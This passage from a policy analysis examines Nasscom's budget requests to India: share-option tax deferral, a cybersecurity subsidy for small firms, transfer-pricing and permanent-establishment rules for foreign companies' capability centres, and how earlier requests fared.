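Deferring the tax also favours shares over cash. An employee who receives a ₹10 lakh cash bonus pays ₹3.12 lakh in tax at once, and gets no refund if they invest the rest in a company that fails. Nasscom can answer that this employee had the cash to pay the tax and could have kept the rest. That justifies a later payment date for shares, but it's a weaker reason to reduce the tax if the shares lose value.

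Much of the relief would go to well-paid people, because senior staff tend to receive the most shares. An executive with 50,000 shares on the same terms would owe at least ₹1.56 crore on a benefit of ₹5 crore. If the cap covered ₹10 lakh of benefit, the executive could defer only ₹3.12 lakh of that tax, while the employee with 1,000 shares could defer the full amount. A low cap would largely answer this objection, though start-ups trying to recruit senior people would probably want a higher one.

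The claim that the present tax drives start-ups offshore needs better evidence. Founders choose where to register for many reasons, including access to investors. Some large start-ups, such as PhonePe and Groww, have moved their legal home back to India under the present rules.

The United States offers a narrower deferral. Section 83(i) of its tax code lets employees of some private companies postpone income tax for up to five years. The company must offer shares to at least 80% of its American staff, and the chief executive, the finance chief and other top earners can't take part. The deferral ends if the company lists, but continues if the employee resigns. Under official guidance, companies keep the shares in escrow so that they can recover the tax. The taxable amount stays fixed, so an employee whose shares fell from ₹1,100 to ₹400 would still owe tax on the full ₹10 lakh.

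Australia can postpone the tax for up to 15 years while a plan's rules genuinely prevent employees from selling. Since July 2022, leaving the job no longer ends the deferral. Except under a separate concession for small start-ups, Australia taxes the shares' value at the end of the deferral as pay, whether it has risen or fallen. Under this rule, at Indian rates, the employee in the example would owe ₹93,600 on a sale at ₹400 and ₹5.93 lakh on a sale at ₹2,000. The employee would have the same protection against a fall as under Nasscom's request, but the government would collect ₹1.64 lakh more on the sale at ₹2,000.

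## Cybersecurity support for small firms

Nasscom's cybersecurity request would mostly help firms outside the technology industry. Nasscom proposes a "contributory" programme with a capped initial allocation for MSMEs in manufacturing and services, according to Business Standard. The money would help these firms set up and maintain basic protections and keep working after an attack. Nasscom argues that small firms need to be secure because they increasingly form part of global technology delivery networks, IANS reports.

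In a contributory programme, a firm pays part of the cost. Neither Nasscom's preferred split nor the size of the cap is public. Suppose a machine-parts maker with 40 employees joins a programme that pays half of the first year's cost. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Item | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist checks the systems and writes a plan | ₹80,000 | None |
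| Setting up backups, firewalls and secure logins | ₹1,20,000 | None |
| Security and backup software | ₹1,00,000 | ₹1,00,000 |
| Two training sessions for staff | ₹20,000 | ₹20,000 |
| Outside audit | ₹80,000 | ₹80,000 |
| Total | ₹4,00,000 | ₹2,00,000 |
| Government pays | ₹2,00,000 | None |
| Firm pays | ₹2,00,000 | ₹2,00,000 |

Over three years the protection costs ₹8 lakh, and the government pays a quarter of it.

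With ₹100 crore, the government could help 5,000 firms like this one. India has more than 7.47 crore MSMEs, according to PIB, so about one in 15,000 would get help. The legal definition covers businesses from a one-person tailor's shop to a manufacturer with a turnover of ₹500 crore, and many of the smallest have little more than a phone to protect. The ministries would have to choose which firms to help, and those that supply larger companies or hold other people's data seem the best candidates.

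### The controls that CERT-In recommends

The programme could use an existing standard for small firms from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, which is part of MeitY. *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises (MSMEs)* (2025) contains 45 recommendations under 15 headings, which fall roughly into five groups.

| Group | CERT-In's controls | What they help to prevent |
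|---|---|---|
| Keeping equipment in order | Asset management, secure configurations, patch management | Break-ins through a forgotten computer, a factory-set password or a fault that the maker has already fixed |
| Blocking attacks | Network and email security, endpoint and mobile security | Forged emails, malicious software and intrusion over the office Wi-Fi |
| Limiting access | Passwords, access control, physical security | Misuse of a stolen password, a former employee's account or an unlocked server room |
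| Noticing and recovering | Logging and monitoring, incident management, data protection and backup | An intrusion that goes unseen for months, or the permanent loss of the firm's records |
| People and oversight | Staff training, third-party risk, governance, vulnerability audits | Staff falling for a trick, a careless supplier, or protections that lapse |

Nasscom's submission may well name the CERT-In controls. Business Today listed "CERT-In cybersecurity controls" among the keywords for its article on the proposals, though other press accounts of the cybersecurity request don't mention them. The controls fit the request fairly well, since they include tested backups and a minimum business continuity plan for a firm's most important applications.

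The controls are mostly voluntary. CERT-In writes that MSMEs "may" use them and "may" hire an approved auditor to check them at least once a year. A few controls repeat existing legal duties, such as reporting certain incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

CERT-In's 45 recommendations are a lot for a small firm. They include continuous network monitoring, quarterly reviews of everyone's access rights, and the separation of administrative, financial and data duties. At the machine-parts maker, one person might handle all three. CERT-In nevertheless calls the list a minimum and advises firms to go beyond it.

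### Why a firm might spend too little

When an attacker gets into a small supplier's systems, other companies can bear much of the damage. Suppose protections that cost ₹2 lakh a year cut the machine-parts maker's risk of a serious attack from 10% a year to 5%. If an attack would cost the firm ₹20 lakh, the protections save it ₹1 lakh a year on average, so they aren't worth buying for the firm alone. But if the attack would also stop a customer's assembly line and cost the customer ₹60 lakh, the protections save the customer another ₹3 lakh a year on average. Together, the two companies would save ₹4 lakh a year from protections that cost ₹2 lakh.

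The World Economic Forum (2025) makes a similar argument about India. Defenders have to cover every entry point across a supply chain because attackers need only one overlooked weakness.

This doesn't by itself justify public money, because the customer could pay ₹1 lakh a year towards the supplier's protection or buy only from firms that have it. Large manufacturers and banks have the bargaining power to insist on protection. A subsidy makes more sense when a supplier has hundreds of small customers, each with too little at stake to check the supplier's security.

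Small firms also lack the staff for this work. Only 12% of small and medium-sized Indian firms monitor their security continuously, according to research by Tata Tele Business Services and CyberMedia Research reported in Business Standard's *Rising cyberattacks push Indian SMEs to boost security spending* (2026). Of the firms that had suffered an incident, 28% made structural changes afterwards. These findings support Nasscom's case that small firms need help. However, 84% plan to spend more on security over the next 12 to 24 months, so part of any subsidy would pay for security they already intended to buy.

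### How often attackers hit Indian MSMEs

In the Tata Tele survey, 40% of firms reported an incident in the past two years, while Kaspersky found that 87% of small and medium-sized Indian businesses had one in a single year. The two surveys can't be measuring the same thing. Kaspersky questioned IT security specialists, whom most small firms don't employ, and it may have counted minor incidents that a factory owner would never notice. Both companies also sell security services, which gives them a reason to publicise high numbers.

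Official figures are of limited help because they don't separate out MSMEs. CERT-In handled over 20 lakh incidents in 2024, 28% more than in 2023, according to the World Economic Forum. The yearly total has more than doubled since 2021, according to ThePrint's *Delhi tops cybersecurity incidents as cases double nationwide since 2021* (2026). Yet private organisations reported 7.3 lakh incidents in 2024, down from 13.9 lakh in 2023, according to a ministerial reply in NewsMobile's *Govt Lists Measures To Counter AI-Driven Cyberattacks In Rajya Sabha*. The fall probably has more to do with reporting than with better security, since private companies are unlikely to have become twice as safe in a year.

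According to KNN India's *Data Gap On Cyberattacks Impacting Business Closures* (2023), the ministry responsible for MSMEs told Parliament in December 2023 that it had no data on cyberattacks against them. Unless that has changed, the government has no baseline for measuring a programme's results.

In April 2026, CERT-In warned that AI tools greatly reduce the time and skill needed for a cyberattack. It said MSMEs are particularly exposed because they often lack monitoring staff and the means to respond quickly (KNN India, *CERT-In Flags Rising AI-Driven Cyber Threats, Warns MSMEs At Risk*, 2026).

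Cheaper attacks matter most to firms that weren't previously worth attacking. For example, if breaking into a small firm costs a criminal ₹50,000 and brings in ₹30,000 on average, the criminal loses money, but the same attack becomes profitable if the cost falls to ₹5,000. How far this has already happened in India is unknown because CERT-In doesn't record which incidents involve AI, according to NewsMobile.

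### Take-up in Britain and Singapore

Britain launched its Cyber Essentials certificate in June 2014. An organisation pays a fee and completes a self-assessment on five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. An outside body checks the assessment, and the certificate lasts a year. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the organisation's systems. Half of Nasscom's aim is to help firms keep working after an attack. Backups aren't among the five controls, so British results can't show whether a programme would achieve that.

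DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes certification rates for private businesses in 2022-23:

| Number of staff | Share with a certificate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.2% |
| 10 to 49 | 3.8% |
| 50 to 249 | 12.6% |
| 250 or more | 30.8% |

After almost ten years, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record. In the government's latest survey of businesses, 5% said they followed the standard, according to IT Brief UK. This is higher than the certified share, presumably because a firm can follow the standard, or believe it does, without being certified.

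An Indian programme would have plenty of applicants even if take-up were low. Just 0.2% of India's MSMEs would be about 1.5 lakh firms, and at ₹2 lakh each they would cost the government roughly ₹3,000 crore. The bigger difficulty is that larger firms may apply first. In Britain, medium-sized firms were about 60 times as likely as micro firms to have a certificate. If the Indian ministries gave out a capped sum in order of application, most of it could go to the firms that need it least. The ministries could reserve part of the money for micro and small firms.

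British firms often get certified because a customer insists. In DSIT's survey, 35% of current and former certificate holders gave government contracts as their main reason. A third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required certification. The government spends very little on running the scheme.

Singapore directly subsidises certification for its own Cyber Essentials mark. It takes between S$250 and S$650 off the fee, depending on how many devices a firm has, according to the Cyber Security Agency's web page *Certification for the Cyber Essentials Mark*. The standard discount applies only to a firm's first certificate, which lasts two years.

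A second Singaporean programme is closer to Nasscom's idea. A small firm hires an outside consultant as its part-time head of security, and the government pays up to 70% of the cost in the first year. CSA (2023) announced the programme as a way to help firms cope with shortages of staff and money. The consultant checks the firm's systems, writes a plan, helps to close security gaps and prepares the firm for certification.

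Take-up has been slow in Singapore too. In 2023 the agency was "heartened" that over 100 companies had the mark or were working towards it, The Edge Singapore reported. By April 2026 the total was still below 500 out of about 300,000 companies, according to *Singapore Cyber Essentials 2025*, a guide by Louhaidia for businesses that sell certification services. There is therefore a commercial reason for the guide to make the gap look large. If the figure is right, fewer than 0.2% of companies are certified, compared with about 0.6% of organisations in Britain, where the scheme is older. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that firms may be more likely to seek certification for a contract than for a discount.

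### Whether certified firms were safer to begin with

The British government's main evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. According to DSIT, organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than those with the same policy but no certificate. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites a later figure of 92% from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate.

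Neither figure shows how many attacks the certificate prevented. Suppose 100 uncertified firms make ten claims a year and 100 certified firms make two, which is 80% fewer. If the certified firms were already careful and would have made only two claims anyway, the certificate prevented no claims.

DSIT found signs of such a difference. Certificate holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified, though certification may have raised their concern. Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five controls anyway. DSIT warns that they may be overconfident, and some interviewees said that certification had revealed weaknesses they didn't know about.

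The evidence is better for the controls than for the certificate. A 2015 study that DSIT cites found that the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined. But the study tested controls that had been set up properly, which a small firm may not manage.

The wealth manager St. James's Place required its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, and the NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80%. Because the requirement applied to careless firms as well as careful ones, self-selection is less likely to explain the fall. But there was no comparison group, and other changes at the company could account for some of the fall.

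India could get a clearer answer at little extra cost if the ministries chose firms by lottery, as they could for retraining, and tracked both the firms selected and those that weren't. If the protections cut the yearly risk of a serious attack from 10% to 5%, about 435 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ministries would need to measure days of lost work or money stolen rather than count incidents, because firms with new monitoring software notice more attacks, which could make the protected group look worse.

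### Paperwork, vendors and later years

A firm can pass an audit without being much safer. Its owner can sign a downloaded security policy even if the firm's backups have never worked. India's skills programme ran into a similar problem when the government paid for certificates. To reduce this risk, the auditor could ask the machine-parts maker to restore yesterday's orders from its backup and log in with the extra security step switched on. Testing costs more than checking documents, so the programme might begin with a few controls, such as backups, updates, secure logins and staff training, and leave the rest of CERT-In's list for later.

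Security companies would receive most of the money. All six outside experts whom CERT-In thanks for help with its controls work for security businesses. One of those businesses, xIoTz, advertises the controls as "enforceable legal obligations" in its *CERT-In MSME Compliance Checklist* (2026), although CERT-In uses the word "may". A small firm that believes the advertisement could pay for an audit that it doesn't legally need.

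Nasscom's members also have a commercial interest in this support. TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech all sell security services, and Nasscom set up the Data Security Council of India, an industry body for data protection. Large IT firms also depend on small suppliers and are harmed when those suppliers are hacked. The request could therefore still be a good one, but Nasscom shouldn't decide which products qualify.

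A subsidy can also raise prices. If the government pays half of whatever the machine-parts maker spends, a vendor might charge ₹5 lakh for the ₹4 lakh package. The government and the firm would each pay ₹50,000 more for the same protection. A fixed payment of ₹2 lakh would give the firm a reason to look for a cheaper vendor, since it would keep the whole saving. According to CSA's *Summary of Initiatives to Help Organisations Enhance Cybersecurity*, Singapore approves vendors in advance and groups their products by the gaps firms find during certification. India could publish prices for such packages and bar auditors from selling products to the firms they audit. Some protections are free. CERT-In advises firms to leave Windows' built-in security switched on and sign up for CERT-In's alerts about infected computers. Several small firms could also share one monitoring service, much like the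 shared facilities Nasscom wants for small IT companies.

The hardest problem is that security costs money every year. In the example, the machine-parts maker still needs ₹2 lakh a year after the subsidy ends. If it lets the software and training lapse, most of the first year's spending is wasted. British small firms improved their basic security in one annual survey but did fewer risk assessments and had weaker continuity planning in the next, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK cyber breaches survey 2026*. Free Press Journal reports that Nasscom wants firms to maintain their protections as well as establish them, so Nasscom seems aware of the problem.

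The government could spread its ₹2 lakh over three years, with ₹1 lakh at the start and ₹50,000 in each of the next two years if the firm passes a test. The firm would then have to pay ₹3 lakh in the first year instead of ₹2 lakh, which might put off the poorest applicants. A contract requirement like Britain's lasts as long as the firm wants the work and costs the government little, but it could shut out suppliers that can't afford to comply. The government could combine the two by paying half of the first year's cost for small firms that handle sensitive data under public contracts, then requiring them to pass a test every year to keep the work.

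## Tax certainty for foreign companies' centres, and what earlier requests achieved

Nasscom's tax requests for GCCs concern how much profit an Indian centre should show on the work it does for its parent, and whether foreign staff who visit the centre or move there can make the parent itself taxable in India. The Indian law firm Trilegal counts both among the significant tax risks of running a GCC. Nasscom wants more certainty because the centres are taking on harder engineering, research and global leadership, according to Business Standard.

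### How much profit belongs in India

Suppose an American bank's centre in Hyderabad spends ₹100 crore a year on salaries, rent and equipment, and the bank is its only customer. The two could set almost any price for the centre's work. The lower the price, the more profit would be booked in the United States instead of India, so Indian law requires an "arm's-length" price, one that unrelated companies would have agreed to. A centre usually charges its costs plus a percentage.

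The argument is about the percentage. A tax officer looks at what independent companies earn on similar work, but one centre may write routine code, run back-office processes and do research. If the officer compares the centre with research firms and the bank compares it with ordinary coding firms, their percentages can differ by several points.

The safe harbour avoids this argument by fixing the margin in advance. Before Budget 2026-27, the margin ranged from 17% or 18% for ordinary software development to 24% for contract research. The Budget announced a single margin of 15.5% for all of this work.

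| Mark-up on costs of ₹100 crore | Profit in India, ₹ crore | Indian tax at 25.17%, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (Nasscom's request for IT services in 2024) | 12.0 | 3.02 |
| 15.5% (new safe harbour) | 15.5 | 3.90 |
| 18% (old upper rate for ordinary software work) | 18.0 | 4.53 |
| 24% (old rate for contract research) | 24.0 | 6.04 |

Certainty can matter more to the bank than a point or two of margin. If the bank pays its Indian centre a 15.5% margin and an officer later insists on 18%, India taxes another ₹2.5 crore of profit, adding ₹63 lakh in tax. If the American tax authority accepts the higher price, the bank deducts the extra ₹2.5 crore at the federal rate of 21%, and the group loses about ₹10 lakh. If the authority rejects it, both countries tax the same ₹2.5 crore and the group loses the full ₹63 lakh.

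The Budget also changed who can use the safe harbour. It merged software development, IT-enabled services, knowledge process outsourcing (specialist work such as financial research) and contract software research into one category, so tax officers have less reason to dispute how a service is classified. It also raised the limit on the value of the services from ₹300 crore to ₹2,000 crore. An automated system will approve applications, and a company can keep the same terms for five years, according to Mondaq.

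The higher limit probably matters more than the lower margin. PIB's figures of 1,700 centres and 1.9 million staff give an average of about 1,100 people per centre. At the industry's average revenue per worker and ₹90 to the dollar, a centre of that size would bill roughly ₹530 crore a year, which is above the old limit but well below the new one. At the same revenue per worker, a centre could employ about 4,200 people before reaching the new limit.

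The safe harbour is optional, so the centres most likely to use it are those from which India might have collected more tax. On costs of ₹100 crore, a research centre that would otherwise have to show a 24% margin saves ₹2.14 crore a year in tax by opting in, while a back office whose competitors earn 12% would pay ₹88 lakh more than it needs to. The back office will opt in only if certainty is worth that much to it. The government also saves the cost of going to court against centres that opt in.

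Larger or more unusual centres can negotiate an advance pricing agreement, in which the tax authority and the company settle the pricing method beforehand. CIO&Leader reports that the government will try to conclude agreements for IT services within two years when no foreign tax authority is involved, though this period can be extended.

The safe harbour may also be least useful to the most ambitious GCCs. The earlier rules reserved it for units that took little business risk and whose parents made the main strategic decisions. If those conditions remain, a Hyderabad centre that designs its parent bank's products and decides which ones to launch could have trouble qualifying. Such a centre is also the most likely to face questions about a permanent establishment.

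### Visitors and the 90-day request

The safe harbour settles how much the Indian centre earns, but the American bank is a separate taxpayer. If the bank has a permanent establishment in India, it also owes Indian tax on the profit connected with that establishment.

Suppose two of the bank's engineers fly from New York to Hyderabad for three weeks to help the centre install a new system. India's treaty with the United States generally treats services as a permanent establishment once they last more than 90 days in any 12 months. But it sets no minimum period for services to a related company, such as the centre, so on the treaty's text a three-week visit can create a permanent establishment.

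The tax on such a visit may be small. If an outside supplier would have charged ₹1 crore for the work and made a ₹20 lakh profit, India would collect about ₹7.6 lakh at 38.22%, the top rate for foreign companies. But the bank would also have to file Indian returns and keep accounts for the visit, and a tax officer could argue that much more of the bank's profit is taxable in India.

Nasscom's proposed limit of 90 days in any 12 months, which 林 reports, would exempt such a visit. American parents would gain more than British ones, because their treaty gives them no minimum period for work at their own centres, while Britain's already allows 30 days for services to a related company. Indian law lets a foreign company rely on the treaty or the Income-tax Act, whichever treats it better, so Parliament could grant the request without renegotiating any treaty. The exemption would also have to cover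 a "business connection", the broader term the Act uses to decide whether a foreign company's profits are taxable.

Parliament would also have to say how to count the days. If six engineers spend 20 days each in Hyderabad, each stays well under 90 days, but together they work 120. The bank would have people there on only 20 days of the year if they all came at once, but on 120 if they came one after another. The reported wording could support more than one of these counts, and a company that sends many people for short visits would want the days counted separately for each person.

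The Supreme Court ruled on visits to a GCC in 2007, in a case involving the American bank Morgan Stanley, whose Mumbai subsidiary did back-office work for the group. It held that visitors who only checked the quality of the work did not create a permanent establishment, but staff sent to work at the subsidiary did. It added that India could not tax any further profit if the price paid to the subsidiary already reflected everything the group did there and the risks involved.

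That last point makes having a permanent establishment much less risky, provided the centre's price is right. But the tax officer and the company may disagree about the price.

### What the Hyatt ruling changed

In July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against Hyatt International Southwest Asia, a Dubai company that oversaw hotels in India under 20-year agreements with their Indian owner. The company had no office of its own in India. It argued that its staff only visited, and that none had stayed the nine months that India's treaty with the United Arab Emirates requires before services create a permanent establishment.

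The court found a different kind of permanent establishment, a fixed place of business. Hyatt set the hotels' policies, had a say over senior staff and finances, and earned fees that depended on the hotels' results, so the court concluded that it carried on its own business through the hotel premises. Hyatt did not need exclusive use of any room, and the length of each employee's stay was not decisive because the company's presence was continuous.

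The Hyatt ruling doesn't make every closely supervised GCC a permanent establishment, because Hyatt ran a business that earned money from guests in India, while the Hyderabad centre serves only its parent. But the ruling does show that a limit on days may not be enough. If Parliament wrote Nasscom's 90-day rule only into the test for services, a tax officer could still argue that a steady stream of visiting managers runs part of the bank's business from the centre's offices. The exemption would need to cover fixed-place permanent establishments as well as service ones.

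### Seconded staff

In a secondment, one company lends an employee to another, often for two or three years. The American bank might send an engineer to Hyderabad, keep paying the salary into an American account and recover the exact cost from the centre.

Suppose the engineer costs ₹2 crore a year. If the centre is the real employer, the ₹2 crore it sends to the bank reimburses a salary on which the engineer already owes Indian income tax, and the bank has earned nothing. If the bank is still the real employer, it has supplied a service. India could then treat the payment as a fee for technical services and tax it at 15% under the American treaty. The tax would be ₹30 lakh, even though the bank made no profit. If the service doesn't fit the treaty's definition of a technical service, the bank's work could create a permanent establishment instead.

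The British energy company Centrica lost a case of this kind in the Delhi High Court in 2014. Its Indian subsidiary supervised outside firms that did back-office work for the group, and borrowed experienced staff from the group's foreign companies to do so. The subsidiary directed their work and reimbursed the foreign companies for their salaries without a mark-up. But the court held that the foreign companies were still the employers, because the staff kept their jobs there and the subsidiary couldn't end that employment. It treated the payments as fees for services and also found that the foreign companies had a permanent establishment in India.

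Other courts have ruled differently on similar arrangements. In 2022 the Karnataka High Court sided with the online retailer Flipkart over staff seconded by its American owner, Walmart. Doshi and Pai (2026) describe the continuing disagreement in *India’s secondment tax dilemma*, citing a recent Delhi High Court ruling about EY's American firm. In *EY US and the unfinished business of India’s secondment doctrine*, Vasudevan, Sawana and Lohade (2026) trace that ruling's implications for permanent establishments as well as technical fees. All five writers work for firms that advise on such disputes, but the judgments do conflict.

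Companies also wanted clearer rules on secondments before the last Budget, according to Outlook Business' *GCCs Await National Framework as States Lure Global Firms*. Press accounts of Nasscom's latest submission don't include a proposed test for who employs a seconded engineer. Parliament could, for example, treat the centre as the employer if it directs the engineer's daily work, bears the full salary and can send the engineer home. Centrica's subsidiary might have passed such a test, so the test could change the outcome of some cases rather than just restate the law.

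### Global managers and the case for wide rules

The tax department has a serious argument for wide rules, and global managers based in India are the best example. Suppose a vice-president at a Bengaluru GCC runs a payments product that the centre's British parent company sells in Europe, and decides its features and prices. The product earns the parent ₹200 crore. Employing her costs the centre ₹3 crore a year, so at a 15.5% mark-up India can tax ₹46.5 lakh of profit on her work and collects about ₹12 lakh.

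If a tenth of that profit came from decisions made in Bengaluru, an Indian permanent establishment would owe about ₹7.6 crore. Under a narrow definition, India would collect ₹12 lakh. Companies can also get around a precise rule, for instance by replacing each visitor on day 89 or by having someone in London sign contracts that the vice-president negotiated. A wide rule lets the tax department consider what people actually do.

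The parent can reply that it paid to develop the product, owns the brand and bears the losses if customers leave. It can also move the vice-president's job to Singapore. India would then lose all the income tax she pays, which is about ₹1.1 crore if she receives the whole ₹3 crore as salary. India would be worse off if it claimed ₹7.6 crore, lost in court after eight years, and led other companies to keep their managers elsewhere.

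If GCCs now do research and lead global teams, as Nasscom argues, uncertainty about their taxes affects more valuable jobs. But it is also harder to maintain that cost plus 15.5% captures everything they contribute.

Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026) describes permanent establishment risk as a complication in otherwise strong business cases for investing in India. The risk has not kept companies away, since they have opened more than 1,700 centres under the present rules. But it may affect which jobs they put there, and the number of centres doesn't measure that.

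A limited safeguard looks easier to defend than a broad one. Parliament could protect managers who supervise colleagues abroad or design products, but still let the tax department act when someone in India regularly negotiates and agrees the parent company's sales. This would be compatible with Nasscom's request, as reported by IANS, that cross-border managerial duties not "automatically" trigger disputes.

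### Restructuring and disputed tax

Nasscom's request on mergers and demergers would help Indian companies as well as foreign ones. In a demerger, a company moves one of its businesses into a separate company. Suppose an IT firm demerges an AI product unit with a tax value of ₹10 crore and a market value of ₹100 crore. If the demerger is tax-neutral, nobody owes tax on the ₹90 crore gain until a later sale. Otherwise, tax at 12.5% comes to ₹11.25 crore before surcharge, even though the firm has received no cash.

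Nasscom wants tax-neutral treatment for qualifying reorganisations, including demergers that use the fast-track route, where a government official, rather than a tribunal, gives approval. Parliament wrote the tax definition of a demerger for schemes that a tribunal approves, so a company that takes the faster route risks losing tax neutrality. The tribunal route, though slower, gives the tax department a better chance to object to a scheme designed mainly to avoid tax.

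Nasscom asks for faster tax appeals, refunds and stays (orders that temporarily stop the tax department collecting a disputed sum). The last Budget halved the usual deposit, so a company disputing a ₹50 crore demand now deposits ₹5 crore instead of ₹10 crore. If it borrows at 10% and wins its money back with 6% interest, the lower deposit saves it about ₹20 lakh a year. A quicker decision would save more, because it would end both the dispute and the cost of the deposit. But quicker appeals need more judges and officials, which a change in tax law can't supply.

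### Earlier requests and their results

Nasscom has made several of these requests before. Its *Suggestions for Pre-Budget Memorandum 2024-25* (2024) contains an early version of the safe harbour request, and Nasscom (2024) summarises the requests for 2025-26. Outlook Business reported the main requests for 2026-27. The table compares some of the requests with what the government did.

| Request | Budgets for which Nasscom asked | What happened | Result |
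|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour with fewer categories, a limit of at least ₹2,000 crore and margins of 10% to 12% | 2024-25, and in less detail 2025-26 | Budget 2026-27 set one category, a ₹2,000 crore limit and a 15.5% margin | Partly granted |
| Faster advance pricing agreements | 2024-25, 2025-26 | Two-year target for IT services in Budget 2026-27 | Partly granted |
| A study of the "angel tax" on start-up investment | 2024-25 | The government abolished the tax in July 2024 | Granted, and more |
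| A central fund for deep technology | 2025-26 | Budget 2025-26 proposed to explore one and gave ₹20,000 crore for private research | Partly granted |
| Better management of tax litigation | 2025-26 | Budget 2026-27 cut the deposit from 20% to 10% | Partly granted |
| A statement that using an Indian data centre doesn't make a foreign cloud company taxable | 2026-27 | Tax holiday until March 2047, with conditions | Granted in another form |
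| A safe harbour for Indian data centres | 2026-27 | 15% on cost for services to related foreign companies | Granted |
| A higher pay ceiling for the hiring deduction | 2024-25, 2025-26, 2026-27 | Still ₹25,000 a month | Repeated |
| Tax deferral on employee shares at all recognised start-ups | 2025-26, 2026-27 | Certificate still required | Repeated in a wider form |
| Use of past losses after mergers of service companies | 2025-26 | No extension to service companies in Budget 2025-26 | Refused |
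| Permanent establishment defined by the treaty wherever one applies | 2026-27 | Absent from Nasscom's response to the Budget | Apparently refused; new request for GCCs |
| Relief for foreign tax that Indian companies can't credit | 2026-27 | Absent from Nasscom's response to the Budget | Apparently refused |

Nasscom asked for the ₹2,000 crore safe harbour limit in June 2024, and the July Budget promised to make the safe harbour more attractive. Nasscom then consulted its members and began a white paper on GCCs' pricing disputes. In February 2025, its *Union Budget 2025-26 Key highlights* (2025) listed the government's renewed promise as a "key win" and the changes themselves as "work in progress". The tax authority raised the limit from ₹200 crore to ₹300 crore the next month. The larger change came in February 2026, about 20 months after Nasscom's request.

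Nasscom counted a promised national framework for global capability centres among its wins in Budget 2025-26, but Outlook Business reported that the centres were still waiting for it as the next Budget approached.

The tax holiday for foreign cloud companies differed from what Nasscom had requested. The tax department had increasingly argued that a foreign cloud company has a permanent establishment in India if it uses an Indian data centre. Nasscom wanted the law to say that ordinary hosting doesn't create one. The government instead exempted the companies until 2047, on conditions that include serving Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The exemption saves the companies more tax if the department was right about the law, but it saves little if the courts would have rejected its view anyway.

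The exemption's conditions then became a problem, which the August bill aims to simplify. It would remove the need for separate notifications of companies and data centres, and allow leased data centres. Nasscom welcomed the bill and warned against turning a measure for tax certainty into an "approval heavy scheme", according to IANS. The warning might also be relevant to a 90-day rule for visitors if every company had to apply for it.

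### Whether clarifications do better than spending

Nasscom's requests for more predictable cross-border tax have done fairly well. The safe harbour, the pricing agreements and the data centre measures all moved in the direction it wanted, and none needed a new budget line. But the government seems not to have acted on the request about the definition of a permanent establishment, which is the closest to what Nasscom now wants for GCCs. Past requests for clarification are therefore a less encouraging precedent for the GCC request than the safe harbour alone would suggest.

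Requests for new spending have not clearly done worse. But the Budget 2025-26 money for private research and start-up funds went to things the government already wanted to promote, and none of it subsidised established IT services firms.

The least successful requests would cut tax on ordinary hiring and pay. The government has not changed the hiring ceiling in three Budgets or extended the share deferral to all recognised start-ups. Cost may be one reason, since a higher hiring ceiling would apply to employers in every industry. The safe harbour also costs some revenue, but it covers only services for related foreign companies and saves work for tax officers. This is only a plausible explanation, because there were so few requests and the government has published no reasons for most of its decisions.

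Even when the government grants a request in full, that doesn't prove Nasscom influenced the decision. Nasscom credits the changes in Budget 2026-27 partly to its own "sustained, data-backed engagement", but it depends on membership fees and so has an incentive to claim credit. Cloud companies, accounting firms and other business chambers wanted many of the same changes. The government also had its own reasons, such as attracting data centres and clearing a backlog of tax cases. Nasscom submits a long list of requests every year, so some would match the Budget even if the list had no influence.

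Nasscom asked for a committee to study the angel tax, and within weeks the government abolished the tax. This went so far beyond the request that it probably had other causes, including years of complaints from founders and investors. The safe harbour is better evidence of Nasscom's influence, because the new limit is exactly the ₹2,000 crore that Nasscom had named. But other groups may have suggested the same figure, and the government didn't accept the margins Nasscom wanted.
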